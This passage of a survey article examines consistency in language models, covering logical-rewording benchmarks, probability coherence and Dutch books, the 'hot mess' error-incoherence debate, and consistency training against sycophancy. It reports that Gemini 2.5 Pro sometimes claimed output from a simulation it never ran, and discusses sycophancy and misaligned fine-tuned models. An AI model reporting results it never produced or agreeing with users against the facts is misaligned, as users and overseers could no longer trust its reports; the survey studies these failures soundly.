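*World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used mistakes in this way to study GPT-4o, and found that the model's mistakes were consistent across phrasings and languages. This suggests that the different prompts lead to the same stored information, and it fits Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits that are partly shared across languages. The evidence is not conclusive, because texts in several languages can contain the same error and a model could learn it separately from each.

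GPT-4o was much less consistent when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. For example, one prompt might ask for the populations of two cities and another might ask which city is larger. A model could answer the second from texts that compare the cities, without using the figures it gives for the first. Wolfram and Schein conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single world model. Their results fit the evidence from reversed and two-step questions, where a model's access to a fact depends much more on the task than on the wording or language of the question.

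### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning removes the layer-order problem in two-step questions. Once a model has written that Mary Shelley is the author of *Frankenstein*, her name is part of the input, so the early layers can look up her birthplace and the model needs only one copy of that fact. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit. Its method roughly matched written reasoning on two-step questions, and beat other methods that skip the writing by more than 20% when fine-tuning had covered the necessary facts. Writing should help with edited facts in the same way, provided the model writes down the new fact before using it.

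Writing out intermediate steps helps less with reversed facts, because no chain of forward facts leads from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son. A model can list likely people and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the right person is on the list. Writing out steps also doesn't guarantee consistent answers across different kinds of prompt. If a model writes down two cities' populations before comparing them, its comparison will match those figures, but it may recall different figures in another conversation.

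Writing before answering works around these gaps but doesn't repair them, because the weights don't change and the same failures return when the model answers immediately. To repair them, developers have to change training. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-step examples to pretraining well before a model has been trained on a trillion tokens, so that it learns to reason with facts while it is still acquiring them.

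## Whether answers to related questions agree

A model can encode every relevant fact and still give answers that cannot all be true. Researchers can detect this from its outputs alone by asking questions related by logic or probability and checking whether the answers are consistent. Strong models now give consistent answers to most logical rewordings of a question and across different decisions about the same uncertain event. Their probability estimates are less consistent, especially when related questions appear in separate conversations.

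### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* introduced CRTBench, a set of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". In one family, every version also tells the model that it is raining:

| Version | Rule in the prompt | Question | Correct answer |
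|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Rain makes the ground wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

A family counts as correct only if the model gets all five versions right, so independent errors alone would lower the score to the base accuracy raised to the fifth power.

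| Model | Base questions correct | Families correct if errors were independent | Families correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 95% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0% | 82% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 95% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9% | 69% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 78% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93% | 96.9% |

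Only the two GPT-5.4 models without reasoning fall below the figure expected if errors were independent. The others exceed it, so their errors seem to be mostly on particular problems.

GPT-5.4-mini is less accurate on particular wordings. It scored 98.7% on the passive version and 94.6% on the negation flip, but 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on the contrapositive. Multiplying these four scores by its base accuracy gives about 57%, close to the 60.3% of families it got right. Its low score on families therefore comes mostly from double negation and the contrapositive, and there is no sign that its answers vary at random. This failure is narrow, but it is still a failure of consistency because the versions are logically equivalent.

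Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal, but just telling it to think step by step raised its score only slightly, to 61.7%. GPT-5.4 failed 47 families both with and without reasoning, but they were mostly different families. Reasoning cut failures on nested negation, such as a question with three separate denials that cats are mammals, from 25 families to 3, but raised failures on questions about "all" and "some" from 4 families to 40. The model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, including 24 of the 50 base questions. Excluding these questions, it got 97.7% of families right with reasoning.

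The researchers describe these answers as overcautious but did not establish the cause. One possibility is that modern logic counts a statement about all unicorns as true even though there are none, so "all" does not imply "some". A model that reasons at length about these words may therefore find gaps in inferences that the answer key treats as valid. The researchers checked the key themselves, without independent annotators.

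### Judgments that have to fit together

Comparisons allow a similar test that links many more answers. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare every pair in a set, for example which of two cities lies further east. If a model's answers agree, the cities can be put in an order that fits every answer. No such order exists if the model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. Lin and colleagues looked for the order that fitted the answers best and counted the answers that contradicted it.

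For DeepSeek-R1, this was about 1% to 10% of answers on sets of dates, and 1% or less on US cities and states. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got about a quarter of its date comparisons backwards. Many models also mishandled the negative longitudes west of Greenwich, so they could have the right locations for two cities and still compare them incorrectly.

In another test, models received ten family relationships among 11 people and had to work out the rest. GPT-4o got 14% wrong and o4-mini 2%. DeepSeek-R1 got 10% wrong and made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. All these models are now old, but the errors show how answers can conflict when they don't come from one shared structure. Anyone who kept a single family tree would notice that the same person was listed as both male and female.

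Professional judgments can depend on one another in the same way. To assess whether a clinical trial is biased, medical reviewers answer 22 questions about its methods. Published rules turn the answers into a risk-of-bias rating for each of five areas, and the overall rating is usually the worst of the five. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the answers and for the area and overall ratings, then checked whether each rating followed from the model's own earlier answers.

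Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always recognised which questions its earlier answers had made irrelevant (98.9%), and its overall rating nearly always matched the worst area (99.6%). Its area ratings followed from its answers 87.6% of the time. Yet only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. Huang and colleagues call this a catastrophic compounding of errors, but multiplication explains most of it. The model's scores for the five areas give

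0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

and it got all five areas right in 46.8% of assessments. The low factor, 0.585, is for the area that covers departures from the planned treatment. A rating can also fail this test because the model weighs its answers by a sensible rule of its own instead of the published one. The test therefore measures obedience to a particular procedure as well as consistency.

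### Probabilities that should add up

The probabilities of a statement and its negation must also add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* on 160 items, each with three possible labels (for example, one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither). For each label, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether the statement that the label applied was true and whether the statement that it did not apply was true, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

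Part of the inconsistency depends on how the model's probability is measured. When it was measured as the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes", the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.29. When the model wrote its probability down instead, the average difference fell to 0.12, and the sums tended to be slightly too high rather than much too low.

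For comparison, Li and colleagues tested Jev, a system built to return probabilities instead of text. Its answers missed the rule by only 0.06 on average, but that is still about five times what random variation between its replies would produce. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule almost perfectly, so not all language models fail this way.

Next-word probabilities also produced a surprising result about size. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested base models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters on facts that imply one another. If a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal. They took the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next word after "A golden retriever is a", and rescaled them to allow for the number of plausible continuations. Treating the two results, p and q, as independent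 chances that each statement holds, the probability of satisfying the implication is

1 − p(1 − q)

A model passes if it scores above this threshold, which equals 0.75 when p and q are both one half. The pass rate fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest tested. It also fell with size in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and in a test that chained two facts together.

Richardson and colleagues point out that this does not show that larger models reason worse. A model with p = q = 0.3 passes with a score of 0.79, because an implication holds whenever its premise is false. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 fails with 0.55, even though it gives both true statements higher probabilities. Larger models were more likely to give the specific word a higher probability than the general one. That may be good prediction, since people who write about golden retrievers usually call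 them dogs rather than something more general. The rescaling cannot correct for this here, because both words follow the same text, so it multiplies their odds by the same factor.

The effect of model size may also depend on which rule is tested. Pass rates for consistency under negation stayed between 16% and 23% at every model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, and cites earlier work in which larger models broke other rules of logic and probability less often.

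### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder, in their study of latent beliefs, required only that a model's answers be predictable from one number per case, not that they obey any rule exactly. They gave the model 16 requests about each case, three for an estimate of how likely something was and 13 for a decision. In the medical domain, for instance, a model might read that a patient is a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, then estimate his chance of kidney disease or decide whether to screen him.

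The researchers inferred the belief from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The strongest models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and weak models scored far lower.

Allowing two latent numbers per case did not improve the predictions, nor did a more flexible link between the belief and the answers. This is good evidence that one quantity accounts for most of what a strong model's answers have in common. The quantity is also easy to measure, since for the best models a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90 (0.40 above chance), the stated probability alone would give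 at least 0.86. A weak model's stated probability predicts its decisions less well.

The study does not establish where the model's estimate comes from. Every request included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model could have worked out a new estimate each time. Separate procedures could also produce consistent answers if they all responded to the same signs of kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict what they do, which is compatible with either possibility.

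### The same choice in three forms

The decisions included a stricter test. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice in three ways, using a number r that they set to 2, 4, 9 or 19. One version told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease, p, was at least 1/(r + 1). Another offered a bet that won r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. The expected gain is

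rp − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). The third version said that missing a case was r times as costly as screening a healthy patient. The average cost of not screening is then rp and that of screening is 1 − p, so screening is better above the same threshold.

The threshold is 20% when r = 4 and 10% when r = 9. So a model that gives the patient a 15% chance of disease should decline when r = 4 and accept when r = 9, whichever description it reads.

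Smolin and Wilder estimated the latent belief at which each model switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined closely, switched near the instructed threshold in all three versions. The weaker models switched further from the threshold, at points that varied with the description. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was described differently. A risk-averse person would do the same, so this need not be irrational, but it means that their choices depended on more than p and r.

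Older models could be much less consistent. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models how likely various events were and then let them bet on the same events in a prediction market. The models often did not even bet in the direction their own probabilities favoured.

### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may also reach a different belief each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability, and split the variation in the answers for a case into two parts:

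share due to reasoning = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between pieces of reasoning, and V_within is the variance among answers that follow the same piece. If one piece leads to answers of around 20% and another to answers of around 40%, with little spread around each figure, V_between's share of the total variance is close to 1. If both pieces lead to the same wide spread of answers, the share is close to 0.

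The result was typically about 0.5, meaning that about half of the variation in a model's stated belief came from the reasoning it happened to produce, and the rest arose afterwards. In a follow-up with all 16 requests, answers that shared a piece of reasoning predicted one another better than answers that did not, sometimes by a wide margin, but answers from different pieces still had some predictive value. The weights seem to give a model a tendency towards a certain belief, and a specific version of that belief then forms in each run.

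Neither of these two models is among the strongest, and the share may differ in stronger ones. In the main experiment, the 16 answers about a case came from 16 separate runs, each with its own reasoning. The strongest models' answers still fitted one number well, so their separate reasoning must usually have led to similar beliefs.

### Updating on evidence

A belief should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models' updates with Bayes' rule. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), Chen and colleagues multiplied the model's initial beliefs about four hypotheses by its own estimates of how likely the evidence was under each, then measured how far the model's new beliefs were from the result.

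With a single hypothesis and its negation, the calculation might go as follows. A model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease. It says that a certain symptom occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. If the patient has the symptom, the model's own figures imply a probability of

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the model says 60% when asked directly, it has not followed Bayes' rule.

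Chen and colleagues tested several ways of having models update on evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on tasks that used the resulting beliefs. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probabilities are wrong, so exact calculation carries the errors forward. In the example, suppose the symptom really occurs in 15% of healthy people rather than 30%. The correct answer would then be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.12) = 60%, which is the answer the model gave directly. Making that answer consistent with the model's other figures would have made it wrong.

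A model that gives inconsistent estimates may contain more information than its separate estimates show, so inconsistency is a poor guide to how much information it contains. But *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* found that models' beliefs often became less accurate after the models received extra information.

Filbry and colleagues tested whether better tools for calculation would help. They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six experiments, and gave the models every probability needed to work out which protein they had. They measured the gap between the correct beliefs p and the model's beliefs q as

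gap = Σ p(h) ln(p(h)/q(h))

summed over the possible proteins h. The gap is zero if the beliefs match, and large if a model rules out a protein that is still plausible.

Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was over 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

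A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this unprompted, but it had no way to run one and sometimes reported output from a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. It had already identified the right method, so its earlier failure came from having no means to calculate. Its success is little evidence about beliefs stored in the weights, because the prompt supplied all the probabilities.

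### Separate conversations

When the probabilities have to come from the model itself, it matters whether the model can see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. A set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability. For example, suppose exactly one of two teams will win a match, and a model gives one a 60% chance and the other 50%. If a ticket on the winning team pays 1, buying a ticket on each team at the model's probabilities costs 1.10 and returns 1, a loss of 0.10 whichever team wins.

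Researchers asked three models for the probabilities of future events in 30 scenarios. They tested three rules: probabilities should add up to 1, equivalent events should get the same probability, and a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one it contains. When each question was in a separate conversation, most of the models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss) in 3 of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B's did in 1.

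Models that can state coherent probabilities within one conversation evidently know the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues suggest that these models lack a common representation that persists between conversations. The improvement within a single conversation may be shallow, though, because a model that can see it gave one team 60% needs only subtraction to give the other 40%. The counts of violations also measure how often models broke the rules but not how badly, since in principle a total of 101% is enough for a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

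*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole set of questions, because it is unclear whether different roles should assign the same probabilities. By that reasoning, different probabilities from a forecaster and a fictional villain would not necessarily be inconsistent, but different probabilities from the same assistant in two conversations would be.

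### Predictable and still incoherent

A model's answers can be predictable from a latent belief and still violate the rules of probability. For example, a model with a latent belief z that a claim is true might answer yes to "Is the claim true?" only if z is above 0.6, and yes to "Is the claim false?" only if z is below 0.4. If z is 0.5, it answers no to both questions. These answers conflict, even though an observer who knows z can predict every answer perfectly. This could explain Qwen3.8-27B's many double rejections.

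Probabilities can be inconsistent for the same reason. Suppose a model always reports the square of its latent belief. If its latent beliefs in a claim and its negation are 0.7 and 0.3, it reports 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58 instead of 1. The reports still rank every case in the same order as the latent beliefs, so their concordance with those beliefs is perfect. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for such distortions in decisions by fitting a separate curve to each request. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also notes that someone can truthfully report beliefs and act on them even though the beliefs are not a valid set of probabilities.

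The latent belief study is also limited because its 16 requests all concern the same event, such as whether one patient has kidney disease. Most rules of probability link different events, or beliefs before and after new evidence. A model could consistently believe that a patient is more likely to have both kidney disease and diabetes than to have kidney disease. Each of the two beliefs would predict its own set of answers well, even though together they violate the rules of probability.

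A stable latent belief is enough to predict a model's next decision about a case. A system that combines a model's probabilities for many events also needs them to follow the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of the current beliefs outside the model, which the model can use in later conversations and people can inspect.

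## Whether larger models and longer reasoning are more consistent

A model that forms a somewhat different belief each time it reasons may also answer the same question differently on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this problem grows as models get larger and reason for longer. Co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had proposed the hot mess hypothesis in 2023, which is that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of consistent goals. The first evidence for it was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

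### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while the failures of a "hot mess" should vary. They compare the second kind of failure to an industrial accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

To separate the two, they used a standard result from statistics:

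error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's typical answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its attempts around the typical answer. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if a model fails the same way every time and 1 if all its error comes from variance between attempts. For a set of questions, the researchers divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

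The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old. The questions came from tests of graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how a model would feel about being disconnected.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning, and on coding tasks that took more actions. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. For Llama 3, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general knowledge questions.

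The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that a network learns the right goal before it can pursue it reliably. However, the smallest networks stalled because they could no longer follow the correct path. Their bias came from a lack of skill, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that are skilled but have the wrong goal.

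### What the ratio rewards

A pass-or-fail task shows how the measure behaves. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the probability of success. The typical score is p and the target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has 0.1. This matches the paper's formula for a coding task with a single unit test (an automatic check that code works). With many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would pass a test on a second attempt, given that it failed the first time.

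That is useful to know when deciding whether to retry, but it is an odd measure of consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use (2p − 1)² instead, which treats steady success and steady failure alike:

| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
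| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Critics of the hot mess paper object that error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every other way. For example, a weak model might never solve 40% of its tasks and solve each of the others 80% of the time, while a stronger model might never solve 5% and solve each of the others 95% of the time. The stronger model has less than a fifth of the error (0.10 against 0.52) and less than half the variance (0.045 against 0.096), but its error-incoherence is higher (0.46 against 0.18).

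The same thing happens on multiple-choice questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the released code on made-up answers to a three-option question. A model that was right in eight of nine attempts scored 1.000, the maximum. One that gave the same wrong answer in eight of nine scored 0.125, and one that spread its answers evenly over the three options scored 0.940. The main version of the measure uses an average that puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and almost all the error counts as variance. Hägele and colleagues got similar trends with the Brier score, but it has much the same asymmetry, giving 0.89 and 0.11 in the first two cases.

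Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data on the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions. They measured how spread out a model's answers were, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt departed from the model's most common answer, and how often the model missed a question it usually got right. All four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so larger models changed their answers less often even on hard questions. These measures also depend on accuracy, because a model that is always right also answers consistently.

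Sohl-Dickstein defends the paper's approach by arguing that simple, measurable quantities have often followed the same trend from toy systems up to large models, so they are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He also argues that AI companies work to reduce total error, and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. Error-incoherence addresses that question. But several simple measures move in opposite directions on the same data, so measurability alone doesn't justify using error-incoherence as a measure of coherence.

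### Does longer reasoning cause the scatter?

Hard questions make models reason for longer and make their answers less certain, so difficulty alone could link long reasoning to inconsistent answers. But difficulty doesn't always raise error-incoherence, because on a single pass-or-fail test a lower success rate means lower error-incoherence. On the coding tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions even though the models also failed more tests, so failures on long tasks were more likely to disappear on a second attempt.

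To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more and less reasoning than the median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer group. This comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that the extra reasoning caused the higher error-incoherence. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can. An attempt that starts badly may also take longer and reach an unusual answer.

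*Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' values skew their numerical estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned longer. Certain first estimates led to both longer reasoning and less bias, which could explain the correlation, so it doesn't show that thinking longer makes the model more objective.

Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of whether it causes inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If reasoning itself made answers less consistent, incoherence should have risen. Unusually long reasoning therefore seems to be more a sign of uncertainty than a cause of inconsistency. Extra reasoning can help or hurt depending on the task, as it did with logical rewordings.

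### Averaging and voting

Averaging several attempts reduces scatter. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities it gave in groups of up to 32. For a group of E independent attempts,

error = bias² + variance / E

The results followed this formula. Variance fell as the groups grew, and bias stayed the same. In the pass-or-fail case with a 90% success rate, averaging nine attempts lowers the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and leaves the squared bias at 0.01, so the error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

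Majority voting can improve accuracy when the correct answer is the most common one, but it reduces accuracy when a wrong answer is more common. If independent attempts are right 90% of the time, a majority of nine is right 99.9% of the time. If they are right 40% of the time and all the wrong ones agree, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. A majority of 101 is then right only about 2% of the time, even though it gives the same answer almost every time.

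*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looked at questions on which the majority answer was wrong and found that the wrong answers clustered on particular options. Some clustering is inevitable, because a wrong answer has to be popular to win the vote, but it was stronger in models built for reasoning. This suggests that their attempts share more mistakes. The paper proposes consulting different models when a model's answers at different stages of its reasoning disagree. This method beat ordinary written reasoning in 12 of 14 tests and consulted other models on only about 17% of the questions. It cannot catch a mistake that the first model makes at every stage.

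Neither averaging nor voting works well for an agent whose actions are hard to undo, such as sending a payment. Both methods require repeating a task and combining the results, which is practical for a science question but not for an action that takes effect each time.

### Newer models on repeated tasks

Measurements from the second half of 2026 mostly show that stronger models are more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve operating online services. The share of tasks a model completed at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share it completed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Weak and strong models therefore differed mostly in reliability. GPT-5.4-mini's average success rate was 26.3 percentage points higher than the share of tasks it completed all five times, while the gap for frontier models was 1.8 to 3.8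 points.

These results are also evidence against the hot mess hypothesis, because the stronger model's failures were more consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 11.4% of its runs, and at least two thirds of those failures were on tasks it never completed. GPT-5.4-mini failed 31.5% of its runs, and less than half of those failures were on tasks it never completed. Eighteen of the tasks may be unfair, because no model ever completed them and their graders check steps that the instructions do not mention. Without those tasks, the share is still higher for Opus, at least half compared with at most 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

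Harder tasks leave more room for variation, and the strongest models differ in how much they vary. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents difficult programming tasks in unfamiliar code. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 9, but Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. Astra's score on a task typically varied by 7.3 points between runs, Opus's by 13.6 and Claude Fable 5.1's by 16.9. Astra might therefore be preferable when the first attempt needs to work, and Opus when someone can check several attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one of OpenAI's Sol models to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability, although their overall score also covers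 robustness to changed conditions and how well a model predicts its own failures.

Whether the remaining errors are random or systematic seems to depend on the task. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report eight colours in order. When two runs on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, which is very unlikely to be chance given how many sequences are possible. *MortarBench* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about mortgage applications from weaker evidence. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong if it had got the first wrong than if it had got the first right, and the ratio for a Gemini model was 10.7. But guessing alone can produce such ratios if some questions are harder than others. If a model guessed on 10% of the questions, with a 50% chance of being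 wrong each time, and always got the rest right, the ratio would be 19.

### Contradictions that are hard to excuse

Variation can also come from the question. A model may read an ambiguous question in two ways, or have no preference between the options it has to choose from. Sonnet 4 switched between the two permitted answers to one question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, which might reflect indifference rather than conflicting goals. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. If p_k is the share of replies that take position k, the effective number of positions is

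exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

with the sum averaged over the questions. It is 1 if a model always takes the same position and 2 if it is evenly split between two.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored about 2.4 and gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. That model also got worse at school mathematics, but several other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves more than ordinary ones without getting worse at it. So capability is not the only thing that determines how consistent a model is, which fits Costa and Vicente's results on unstable characters. The test is deliberately lenient, and Graham and colleagues do not claim that a good score proves a model coherent.

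Greater capability thus tends to bring more agreement between attempts at the same task and decisions that are easier to predict from a single belief. Error-incoherence is a poor measure of agreement between attempts because it rises with the success rate, and it does not measure agreement between answers to different questions at all. If a model always gives the same circular set of comparisons, at least one answer is wrong, but its error-incoherence is 0 because its answers never vary. A model with one stable false belief gets the same score. The measure also does not apply to open-ended goals, because bias cannot be defined without a correct answer.

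## Training models to agree with themselves

More capable models tend to agree with themselves more often, but developers can also train for agreement directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize contradictions between answers that each look reasonable. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) trace several failures to this limitation, including facts that a model can recall in only one direction and answers that change to suit the user. Consistency training instead scores related answers together. Unlike training on written principles, it doesn't require anyone to describe the right conduct.

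### The objective

Developers start with two versions of an input, such as two wordings of a question, or with two samples from the same input. They measure how much the results differ and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the quantity to reduce as

loss = average of d(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two versions, f is what the developers compare (the answers, their probabilities or the activations), and d measures the difference. The formula does not include the correct answer, so they can use questions that nobody has answered.

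The two answers don't have to be identical. "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" need opposite answers, so d would penalize answering yes to both. Pres and colleagues would also compare a model's behaviour with its own account of that behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail this comparison on addition, because it describes how it adds incorrectly. Training could reward accounts that correctly predict what the model does.

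A model can satisfy the formula without becoming more useful. If it answered "cannot be determined" to every question, its answers would never conflict. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the ordinary training objective and adding disagreement as a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · disagreement

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for agreement. The paper acknowledges that the penalty could make a model too rigid for tasks in which the context should change the answer, and leaves open when this happens.

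### A sum with a wrong hint

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of the method on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For example, a plain prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, while a second prompt asks the same question but adds that the user likes answer A.

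In output matching, the model first answers the plain prompt. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the prompt with the hint:

loss = −ln P(answer to plain prompt | prompt with hint)

If the model answers B to the plain prompt but gives B only a 30% probability after the hint, the loss is 1.20. At 90%, the loss is 0.11.

Activation matching trains the network's internal state instead:

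loss = average of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model in training, and h₀ is those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers every layer and all the words that the two prompts share at the end, here the question and its options. This training never uses an answer. To test whether the idea could work, the researchers first copied activations from the plain prompt into a run on the prompt with the hint. With this change, Gemma 2 2B resisted the wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

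Both kinds of training made models more resistant to wrong suggestions on a general knowledge test:

| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a hint never changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The target answers came from the model itself, and this mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the researchers instead trained it on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

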